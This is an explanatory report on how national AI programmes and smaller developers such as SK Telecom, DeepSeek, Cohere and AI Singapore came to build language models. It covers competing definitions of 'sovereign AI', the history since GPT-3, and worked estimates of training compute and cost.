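# National AI programmes and smaller language-model developers: how model building has spread, and what follows for governance and concentration

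## What counts as a national AI programme, and who are the smaller developers?

A national AI programme puts public money into domestic computing power, AI models or data. A smaller developer is a start-up, non-profit or public laboratory that trains its own language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without the resources of the dozen American and Chinese companies that dominate the field. In 2020 only a few firms, nearly all American, could train a large language model. Dozens of governments, start-ups and laboratories have since joined them, some by building their own models and many by adapting other developers' models. How much has changed depends partly on what is counted, because governments and researchers use the same terms, especially "sovereign AI", to mean quite different things.

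### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A.X K1, from the South Korean telecom company SK Telecom, has 519 billion but uses only about 33 billion for any one token, according to the company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

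A model's weights usually start as random numbers, which training adjusts until they are useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by experts from many countries, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. In pre-training, they run the text through the model, compare its predictions with what actually follows, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and a broad range of facts. Pre-training takes weeks or months and, for the most advanced models, tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. SK Telecom used far fewer for A.X K1, which it pre-trained in about 73 days on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia GPUs, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government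 projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP.

A freshly pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, targeted set of data, such as example answers or medical records. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the attempts, or an automatic check can, such as whether code runs. These later stages need much less text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that about 8.2 trillion of the roughly 8.5 trillion tokens SK Telecom used for A.X K1's successor went into pre-training. But the *International AI Safety Report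 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to these later stages and to heavier computing during inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

Developers can also skip pre-training by fine-tuning an existing model, known as a base model. CNAS found that most countries with model projects do this because it costs a fraction as much as training from scratch, which means starting with random weights and copying nothing from another model. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean start-up Upstage copied about 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters from its own previous model. Strictly, that means Solar Open 2 was not trained from scratch. But people mostly care about the distinction because they worry about dependence on other developers, and reusing its own weights did not make Upstage dependent on anyone else.

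The label also covers less than it seems to. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. No weights change hands, so a model can start from random numbers and still owe much of its skill to another company's. (It need not. Upstage used a form of distillation to merge twelve specialised versions of its own model into one.)

After training a model, a developer can release the file containing its weights or keep it private. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. SK Telecom released A.X K1 this way, under a licence that allows commercial use. A developer that keeps the weights private can sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's computers. Customers then depend on the developer, which can raise the price,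 replace the model or cut them off. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids these risks but still needs the hardware to run the model, and the developer may not have released the training data and code.

### Strategies, programmes and the AI stack

Policy writers describe AI as a stack of layers: energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. Few countries control every layer, and few could. A national programme can fund any one layer and leave the others to foreign suppliers. A.X K1, for example, has Korean weights but ran on American-designed chips.

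A national AI strategy, by contrast, is a document in which a government sets out its aims. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), lists recent strategies from countries including Ethiopia, Ghana, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica. Stanford HAI warns that its count captures what governments have published and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress". The count doesn't show, for example, whether a ministry has bought any chips since its government published a strategy.

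For a programme there has to be money, or something worth money. To enter CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project must meet three conditions:

- **Material government support.** There must be a documented instrument, such as a law, a contract or an official strategy that names the project, and also a contribution: funding, a stake from a sovereign wealth fund, land, tax credits or an allocation of computing time. A minister's endorsement does not count.
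- **Sovereign intent.** The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
- **Substantive deployment.** The public contribution must reach $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Where a government does not disclose the budget, CNAS looks for a documented route by which public capital reaches the project and for signs of scale, such as the size of the model.

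The project must also have begun, or received new AI-specific investment, on or after 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release. Computing hardware must be located in the country or its region, but a model or dataset may be elsewhere. CNAS excludes regulation without investment, corporate "sovereign" products without government backing, most research grants, and contracts that only buy commercial AI services for civil servants.

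The minimum funding thresholds are set low to keep poor countries on the list. As a result, a modest fine-tuning project and a multi-billion-dollar data centre each add one to the total, which stood at 184 projects in June 2026. The count is therefore a better measure of how many governments are trying than of how much any of them can do.

CNAS also chose to exclude the United States and China, because it built the index to track other countries. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it leaves out a lot of state activity. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI counted 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, nearly twice the 44 in all of Europe and Central Asia.

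### What "sovereign" means

What counts as a national AI programme depends partly on its goal, which is disputed. Sovereign AI, loosely, is the aim of giving a state more control over the AI it depends on. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity "to act deliberately and make independent decisions" about how AI is developed, used and governed. By this definition, a country could be fairly sovereign without its own model if it had real alternatives and the institutions to choose between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts "harder" versions of the idea, in which every part of the stack is domestic, with "softer" ones, in which the state keeps some leverage over its suppliers. Most countries cannot achieve the hard version, and the soft version can create false confidence because the suppliers keep leverage too.

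The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University prefers the term "partial sovereignty". In its view, real stacks are hybrids, so it is useful to ask which layers a state controls and why it wanted those. India, for example, pays for its own models and datasets but rents much of its cloud capacity from American firms. CSET treats the United States and China as cases of sovereign AI like any other, while CNAS leaves them out.

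Other usages differ more widely. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, describe a dominant view that a state is sovereign to the degree that it can build, own and reproduce the stack. On this view, only the United States, and to a lesser extent China, would qualify. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, took the opposite position in February 2026, when he told governments that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* sums up this offer as "you buy it, and it's yours". Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, points out that the European Union uses the term for keeping foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, while Malaysia uses it for hosting both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres.

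Whether the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud counts as sovereign AI depends on the definition. The project has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the American company Oracle operates it in the emirate for an Abu Dhabi government department. CNAS lists it as a sovereign AI project because a public body sponsors it and the hardware is in the country. For Kratsios it would be close to the ideal case. On the production view it is an American system located abroad, so it does not count. CSET's approach would assess it layer by layer, finding local control over where the data is stored and foreign control over chips and cloud software. Stanford's definition depends on facts missing from the index entry, such as whether Abu Dhabi could replace Oracle if relations soured. Totals of "sovereign AI" from different sources are therefore not comparable unless readers know which of these tests each compiler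 applied.

### The largest firms and everyone else

The largest firms are those with the most money and computing power for AI. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI; in China, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Smaller developers include start-ups such as Mistral in France and public efforts such as Switzerland's Apertus. A company that only builds products on other firms' models does not count as a developer here. Three organisations are hard to classify under these definitions.

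DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model unsettled the industry in 2025. It was founded in 2023 and belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer (Fortune, 2026). High-Flyer was its only funder until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, and until then DeepSeek was plainly a private start-up. It raised outside money twice in 2026. In the first round, investors had to accept non-voting shares in a partnership. The one exception, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. State investors supplied about 2% of that round but about 27% of the second, worth nearly $16 billion, in October, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Yang's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

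The vehicle for the October investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If shares were allotted in proportion to money invested, state investors got a little under 5% of the company in that round. This looks like influence well short of ownership, and DeepSeek still fits best among the smaller developers, although "smaller" is an odd word for a company worth about $92 billion with Tencent among its backers. This mix of state and private investment is common in China. Government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, against fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook cited in Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.

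SK Telecom is hard to classify for a different reason. It is an established telecom operator, neither a start-up nor a public laboratory, and it built A.X K1 by leading a consortium that included a games company, a chip designer and two universities. According to CNAS, South Korea's science ministry gave grants, while SK Telecom obtained the GPUs itself. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry has since eliminated several rival teams from its national model competition and promised more Nvidia chips to the remaining three, including SK Telecom's. The project is clearly a national AI programme. For most purposes the company belongs with the smaller developers, because they have less computing power than the largest firms, and 1,536 GPUs is a small number by comparison.

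Cohere is a Toronto start-up that builds models for businesses and governments. In October 2026 Canada committed to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.14 billion according to Chang (2026) in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. Under the terms described in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country. The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports. Nvidia and other private investors are also buying stakes. The deal seems to pass every CNAS test, so the investment is a national AI programme, while Cohere itself is still a smaller developer.

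## How did language-model building spread beyond a few firms?

Canada now has a stake in Cohere, but its AI policy began by funding people, and nobody proposed then that the country should own a model. In March 2017 the federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research institute, to run what CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* calls the world's first national AI strategy. Google had bought the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton's year-old start-up in 2013, and other American companies then hired away Canadian students and professors, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*. University administrators and executives lobbied for help. The resulting programme funded recruitment and research in Montreal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton, as Amii (2017), the Edmonton institute, announced.

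Other governments were also making plans for AI, and the British investor Ian Hogarth listed their efforts in *AI Nationalism* (2018). South Korea had pledged $863 million in 2016, partly because a program from the London laboratory DeepMind had just beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. France had promised €1.5 billion over four years and required government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies. Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would destabilise economies and militaries enough to force states to act, and that they would increasingly protect "national champions" from foreign buyers.

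Hogarth also ranked nine actions a state could take, from common (funding research) to rare (nationalising a company), and expected states to take the rarer ones more often. Training a model was not on the list. But Hogarth noted that the leading firms' computing bills, then in the hundreds of millions of dollars, were small compared with a government's budget, so in theory Germany or Singapore could compete directly with the United States and China.

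The language of sovereignty came from a different debate about the internet. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, trace it to a 2010 Chinese government white paper that asserted control over the internet within China's borders. In Europe, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance made the idea more influential. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, found that European public bodies that dropped the dominant software before 2020 mostly wanted to save money or avoid being locked in to one supplier, while those that dropped it later more often cited sovereignty. The European Commission included "technological sovereignty" in its digital strategy in February 2020, three months before OpenAI published GPT-3.

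### Matching GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task from a few examples in the request, without further training. OpenAI described its method in a paper but withheld the weights and sold access through an API. GPT-3's training text was 92.7% English and less than 0.02% Korean, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

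Kim and colleagues worked for Naver, the company behind South Korea's dominant search engine. By October 2020 Naver was planning Korean and Japanese models to surpass GPT-3, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness*. That month it switched on its own supercomputer, and in May 2021 it announced HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters. By then several Chinese groups were also building language models, and over the following year start-ups, volunteers and a French public supercomputing centre joined in. The table lists the main efforts outside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

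| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | Huawei, with a state-backed laboratory |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | 204 billion | Naver |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 12 | 1.75 trillion | Mainly the Chinese state |
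| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 14 | 178 billion | Venture capital |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, volunteers | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
| OPT-175B | Meta, United States | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Meta |
| YaLM 100B | Yandex, Russia | June 2022 | 25 | 100 billion | Yandex |
| BLOOM | BigScience, international | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | French state agencies and Hugging Face |
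| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion | Zhipu, a start-up |

The parameter counts make some of these models look stronger than they were. A model needs enough text and computing to make use of its size. Kim and colleagues noted that PanGu-alpha's developers had finished the 2.6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions but were still training the 207-billion one. Its estimated training compute was about a sixth of GPT-3's. Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters are not comparable with the other counts, because only a small part of the network processed each token.

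HyperCLOVA is harder to judge because Kim and colleagues gave details only of versions up to 82 billion parameters. They copied GPT-3's general design, used Nvidia's free Megatron-LM training code, and gathered about 560 billion tokens, nearly half of them from blogs. Training the 82-billion version on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. Naver later offered a version trained on twice as many tokens, which would have taken about half of GPT-3's training compute by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). HyperCLOVA did well at classifying Korean film reviews and answering questions about Korean passages, but its translations into English were poor, probably because its training data contained so little English.

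Naver presented HyperCLOVA as a way to achieve "AI sovereignty" for Korea against models that mostly worked in English or Chinese. Kang, in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty* (2021), reported that the company had bought its supercomputer the year before for the same stated purpose. Naver, which had a domestic market to defend, was therefore using the phrase well before Nvidia took it up. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, saw the announcement as part of a trend of "different nations asserting their own AI capacity". VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, which quoted Clark, also reported a view among experts that such models were prestige projects which showed only that existing techniques could be scaled up.

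Start-ups relied on investors to fund model building. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1, so a training run costing millions was a large risk for the company. It kept the model's weights private and sold access. Cohere and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, both founded in 2019, also raised venture capital to build models for business customers.

EleutherAI, a loose collective of researchers who met online, had no money but wanted to build a free copy of GPT-3. They first used chips that Google lent to researchers, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, then a young cloud company, gave them computing time because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need to train large models. Two people did most of the work on the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

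Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3. Its average score across 14 shared tests was about 2% below GPT-3's. Meta published the training code and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them.

BLOOM, which covered 46 human languages, followed two months later, and anybody could download it. It came from BigScience, a research workshop rather than a company or formal consortium, which the American AI company Hugging Face set up with two French public computing bodies. Academics, company staff and independent researchers from many countries took part. The French agencies CNRS and GENCI contributed €3 million for training on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris, and Hugging Face supplied much of the engineering. BLOOM is the clearest early case in Europe of a government paying for a large language model, although the French state bought computing time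 for an outside project rather than hiring its own team.

### What slowed the spread and what sped it up

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) summarises about 500 hours of work by Ben Cottier, who studied this period while it was still going on and interviewed or corresponded with roughly 30 experts. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven of the nine were "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they predicted text, used their whole network for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. For each model, he looked at who built it, what it cost, and how the developer got the necessary knowledge, whether by reading open publications, copying an existing model exactly, making small changes to known methods, or discovering it independently.

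DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first deliberate copy of GPT-3 to be shared, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

The second delay was long mainly because computing was expensive. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and the whole project about $49 million, including failed runs and experiments. Across the projects, computing cost around 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise was the next obstacle, since few people had trained models of this size and a team without them would waste much of its computing budget. Data mattered less, since collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost perhaps $660,000. Cottier stressed that these figures are rough, because many of the ranges span a factor of ten and the study covered only nine cases from one area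 of AI.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) argues that they lacked the conviction that making language models larger would pay off so predictably. GPT-3's success gave them that conviction, even though OpenAI kept the model's weights private. Cottier guessed that it brought forward both companies' work by about six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months. Most of the excitement came after people began posting examples from OpenAI's API on Twitter, not when the GPT-3 paper appeared.

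Donated computing helped smaller groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience most, followed by free training software. Nvidia's Megatron-LM formed a large part of the code for OPT, Jurassic-1, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM. Published settings also helped EleutherAI, which saved perhaps a month of trials by copying GPT-3's. Cottier called the general process a "diffusion cascade", in which developers publish datasets and software separately, and together these let others rebuild a model whose owner never released it.

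Later events confirmed much of this, particularly on cost. OPT-175B's final run had already cost only about $1.7 million, mostly because newer chips did more computing per dollar. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3 with a third of the computing. In February 2023 Meta released a 13-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, that beat GPT-3 on most tests.

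Cottier also thought it more likely than not that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less, and they did. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or the computing power used to train it.

Cottier's forecast of how many developers would follow is harder to check. Allowing for scarce talent, he expected about 20 more to train GPT-3-like models by August 2024. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted models instead of developers, and found 81 above the same 10²³ FLOP threshold by the end of March 2024, 42 of them from 2023 alone. The models came from 18 countries, but that number overstates the spread. American developers made 43 of them, Chinese developers 19 and British developers 6 (all DeepMind's). Only 10 came from single countries elsewhere, so at least five of the 18 countries must have been counted only because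 of international collaborations. The threshold was also low by then. A training run of that size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices, and the largest models had used more than a hundred times as much computing.

Companies made 71 of the 81 models on their own. This fits Cottier's finding that academics and state laboratories had not built such models without a company's help. But the exceptions had begun to matter, and the most important was in Abu Dhabi.

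### From ChatGPT to "sovereign AI"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let ministers with no technical background try a language model for themselves. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) credits ChatGPT with starting the global race to build such systems and with making governments worry about their economies, security and societies. The European Union responded mainly with regulation, while others decided to build models. In March 2023 the British government announced a plan to spend more than £900 million, which Naver described as a plan for a "BritGPT" in *HyperCLOVA X*, published on the European Commission's Futurium site. Most of that money was for computers, and a new government cut back the promised AI funding in 2024.

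Spain's effort predates ChatGPT. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that in 2022 the country allocated €1 billion over five years to promote its languages, partly with the aim of selling AI services in Latin America.

Meta's 13-billion-parameter model belonged to a family called Llama, whose weights Meta meant to give only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Governments could now adapt an existing model instead of renting a foreign one or spending millions to train their own from scratch. Taiwan began a $7.4 million project that year to adapt Llama with Taiwanese text and give its people an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then built the second version on Llama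 3 and the third on a Google model.

Adapting a model could produce surprising results. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy released a separate test model for traditional Chinese. When asked about National Day, the model gave China's date, 1 October. The academy blamed hallucination and unexpected uses, but Chavez says training data from China probably contributed.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon models from scratch. Falcon-40B replaced Llama at the top of a widely watched ranking of open models in mid-2023. Falcon-180B followed in September, and Rahman and colleagues found that no downloadable model had used more training compute as of March 2024. Cottier had observed that states preferred to sponsor existing teams, but this state laboratory was briefly ahead of Meta. The institute still trained Falcon-180B on rented Amazon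 servers and mostly English text, using about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

Mistral showed that scarce expertise could move to new firms. Its founders left Meta and DeepMind and raised €105 million in the company's first funding round in mid-2023, according to Dale's *Sovereign AI in 2025* (2025). Five years after Hogarth had worried about Google's ownership of DeepMind, researchers from the lab were helping to start a French company. The French and German governments supported the 2023 funding rounds of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Strict rules could now hurt countries that had their own model developers, and during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that regulation alone could hold back a country's AI industry.

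Nvidia took up the idea last and did the most to spread it. Dale dates the term "sovereign AI" to about 2020, in European debates about data protection, and credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with making it prominent, starting with an investor call in November 2023. Huang had a clear commercial motive, since cloud companies and well-funded laboratories were already buying Nvidia's chips in bulk and governments were the next customers with large budgets. Yew and colleagues fear that firms selling sovereignty will get to define it, and compare a map of Nvidia's sovereign AI projects around the world, from its 2024 investor presentation, with a 1942 "War Map" from the oil company Esso.

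Huang's pitch moved attention from models to the machines that run them. In 2024 France spent about $44 million on 1,456 Nvidia chips for its Jean Zay supercomputer. That October Denmark opened Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia chips, funded mostly by the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Huang deserves only some of the credit. He gave governments a name for such purchases, but many already wanted to make them. France had been running a public supercomputer for years, and researchers everywhere were short of chips.

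### The reaction to R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek reported a strikingly low training cost. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries".

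Several governments first treated DeepSeek as a security problem. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and within days Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government devices. South Korea's regulator investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without proper safeguards, and in February the company temporarily withdrew its app from Korean stores. These measures applied to a service that sent conversations to China, but people could still run R1 on their own machines.

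Governments also announced a great deal of spending that winter, but not all of it was a response to R1. Britain published its 50-point AI plan a week before the release, and the companies behind Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project in the United States, announced it one day after. In December, the European Union had agreed to pay for seven "AI factories". Its much larger InvestAI plan, which aimed to raise €200 billion, a quarter of it public, came in February, when ministers were well aware of R1, but planning on that scale must have begun earlier. R1 probably did more to change what governments thought they could get for the money than to prompt the spending.

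India responded most directly. On 30 January its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, and the government invited proposals for Indian models trained from scratch.

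## How does a smaller developer train a model, and what does it cost?

Any team that answered India's call had to start by working out how large a model it could afford. Developers estimate this using the rule of thumb that training compute, in FLOP, is about six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller jobs, mainly the comparisons between words that are far apart in a long text, so the true figure is a bit higher.

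The rule counts active parameters because many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A.X K1 has 192 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. All 519 billion parameters must fit in the chips' memory, but only about 33 billion are used for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need nearly 16 times as much computing to train on the same text. It would probably be a better model, but the mixture-of-experts design suits a developer with few chips. For A.X K2, SK Telecom raised the number of experts to 256 and the total size to 688 billion parameters. The active count stayed at 33 billion, so the extra size added almost no computing per token.

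### A.X K1 as a worked example

SK Telecom worked backwards from a deadline, since it had about four months to build A.X K1 for South Korea's national competition. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, it expected to have 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 75 days and assumed that each would sustain 384 trillion operations a second. Multiplied together, these gave a budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company chose the model's size and the amount of text to fit. The formula gives a slightly smaller number for the model it built:

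6 × 33 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

SK Telecom's chips were slower than planned. In tests, the first configuration ran at only 95 trillion operations a second per chip, because the chips spent so long waiting for data from each other. Engineers raised the rate to 261 trillion by changing how they divided the model among the chips. They then reached 302 trillion by switching much of the arithmetic to less precise 8-bit numbers and making one further change. A less experienced team with the same hardware might have needed three times as long. Even with these improvements, SK Telecom was behind its plan, and several days into the run it increased the number of chips from 1,024 to 1,536. Pre-training took about 73 days.

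Using 1,024 chips for all 73 days would have taken SK Telecom 1.8 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and using 1,536 would have taken 2.7 million. Because the company added the extra chips so early, the real figure was probably about 2.6 million. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average of about 210 trillion useful operations a second per chip, or roughly 70% of the best rate in the tests. Some of the shortfall comes from work that the formula leaves out, and some must come from slow early days and stoppages.

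SK Telecom has not published what it paid, but rental prices give an idea. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price 2.6 million chip-hours cost about $18 million, and the full range of 1.8 to 2.7 million hours costs $12 million to $19 million. Other prices give quite different answers:

- Amazon's cloud division lists $6.24 an hour for H200s reserved in Seoul in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which makes about $16 million.
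- A smaller cloud company listed $3.49 in July 2026, according to Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?*. That would be about $9 million, if anybody could rent 1,536 connected chips at that price.
- SK Telecom trained the model in late 2025, when chips were cheaper to rent. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that Amazon charged $36.18 an hour for eight H200s before January 2026. At about $4.52 a chip, the run would have cost roughly $12 million.

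An outsider can't estimate the cost much more precisely than $10 million to $20 million. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 250 times as much as A.X K1. The largest firms have mostly stopped publishing such figures, so there may well have been bigger runs since.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The low cost that startled investors in January 2025 was for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds more than for A.X K1. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia had modified to meet American export rules. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for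 a total cost of $5.576 million.

That is nearly the same number of chip-hours as training A.X K1 took. At $2 an hour, SK Telecom's run would have cost about $5.2 million, so most of the gap between the two headline costs comes from the assumed price per chip-hour. DeepSeek did get about 50% more useful arithmetic from each hour, on chips with about the same advertised speed. This is a real engineering achievement, but a much smaller one than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

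DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Cottier estimates that the whole GPT-3 project cost about four times as much as its final run. SK Telecom trained a 20-billion-parameter model as a rehearsal for A.X K1, and the 2.6 million chip-hours do not include that training.

Staff costs are another large omission. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that chips and research staff were the biggest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, each costing tens of millions of dollars. A small team costs far less, but experienced people are scarce, and the developer has to pay them for longer than the 73 days of the run.

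Preparing data takes computing as well as labour, and the chip-hours for pre-training do not include that computing. SK Telecom used one language model to rephrase Korean web pages and another to extract text from PDF files, and says that such methods added trillions of tokens to A.X K1's training text. For A.X K2 it started with about 16.2 trillion tokens, twice what it had time to use. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes how a large model graded a sample of documents for difficulty and educational value, and a small model trained on those grades scored the rest.

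The rental price is also hypothetical for a company that owns its chips, as DeepSeek did. It trained V3 on 2,048 of them. At around $30,000 each, a plausible price at the time, they would have cost about $60 million, before servers, networking and a building. An owner can spread this over many models, so only part of it counts towards the cost of V3. But a newcomer needs either the $60 million or a cloud company willing to rent it 2,000 connected chips for two months.

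### Starting from another developer's model

Developers can avoid most of this cost by adapting an open-weight model. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments compare these routes by the control each gives as well as by cost, drawing partly on their own experience with Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus. A developer that adapts an open-weight model controls the resulting weights and decides where to run them, but it usually knows little about the text used to train the base model.

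In continued pre-training, the developer trains a base model further on next-token prediction, using text that the original developer neglected. For SEA-LION's third version, in 2024, AI Singapore trained Google's Gemma 2, a model with about 9 billion parameters, on about 200 billion more tokens, with a large share in South-East Asian languages. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Google had already trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. At the speed of SK Telecom's chips, AI Singapore's training would take about 14,500 chip-hours, or $100,000 at the November 2026 price.

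Building on an existing model is cheaper, but it brings some problems. A model trained further on only new text tends to forget what it learned before, so developers mix in English and computer code and spend part of the training budget on things the model already knew. They also usually keep the base model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English can split a Burmese word into many tokens, and each token takes computing every time somebody uses the model. SK Telecom, which started from scratch, could design a vocabulary of about 164,000 tokens around Korean and four other languages.

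AI Singapore also depends on at least one developer continuing to publish good base models. Google can't take back a model that others have downloaded, but it can keep the next one private. If it did, AI Singapore could probably switch to another developer's model, as it did when it moved from Meta's to Google's, because there are several good open-weight models for now.

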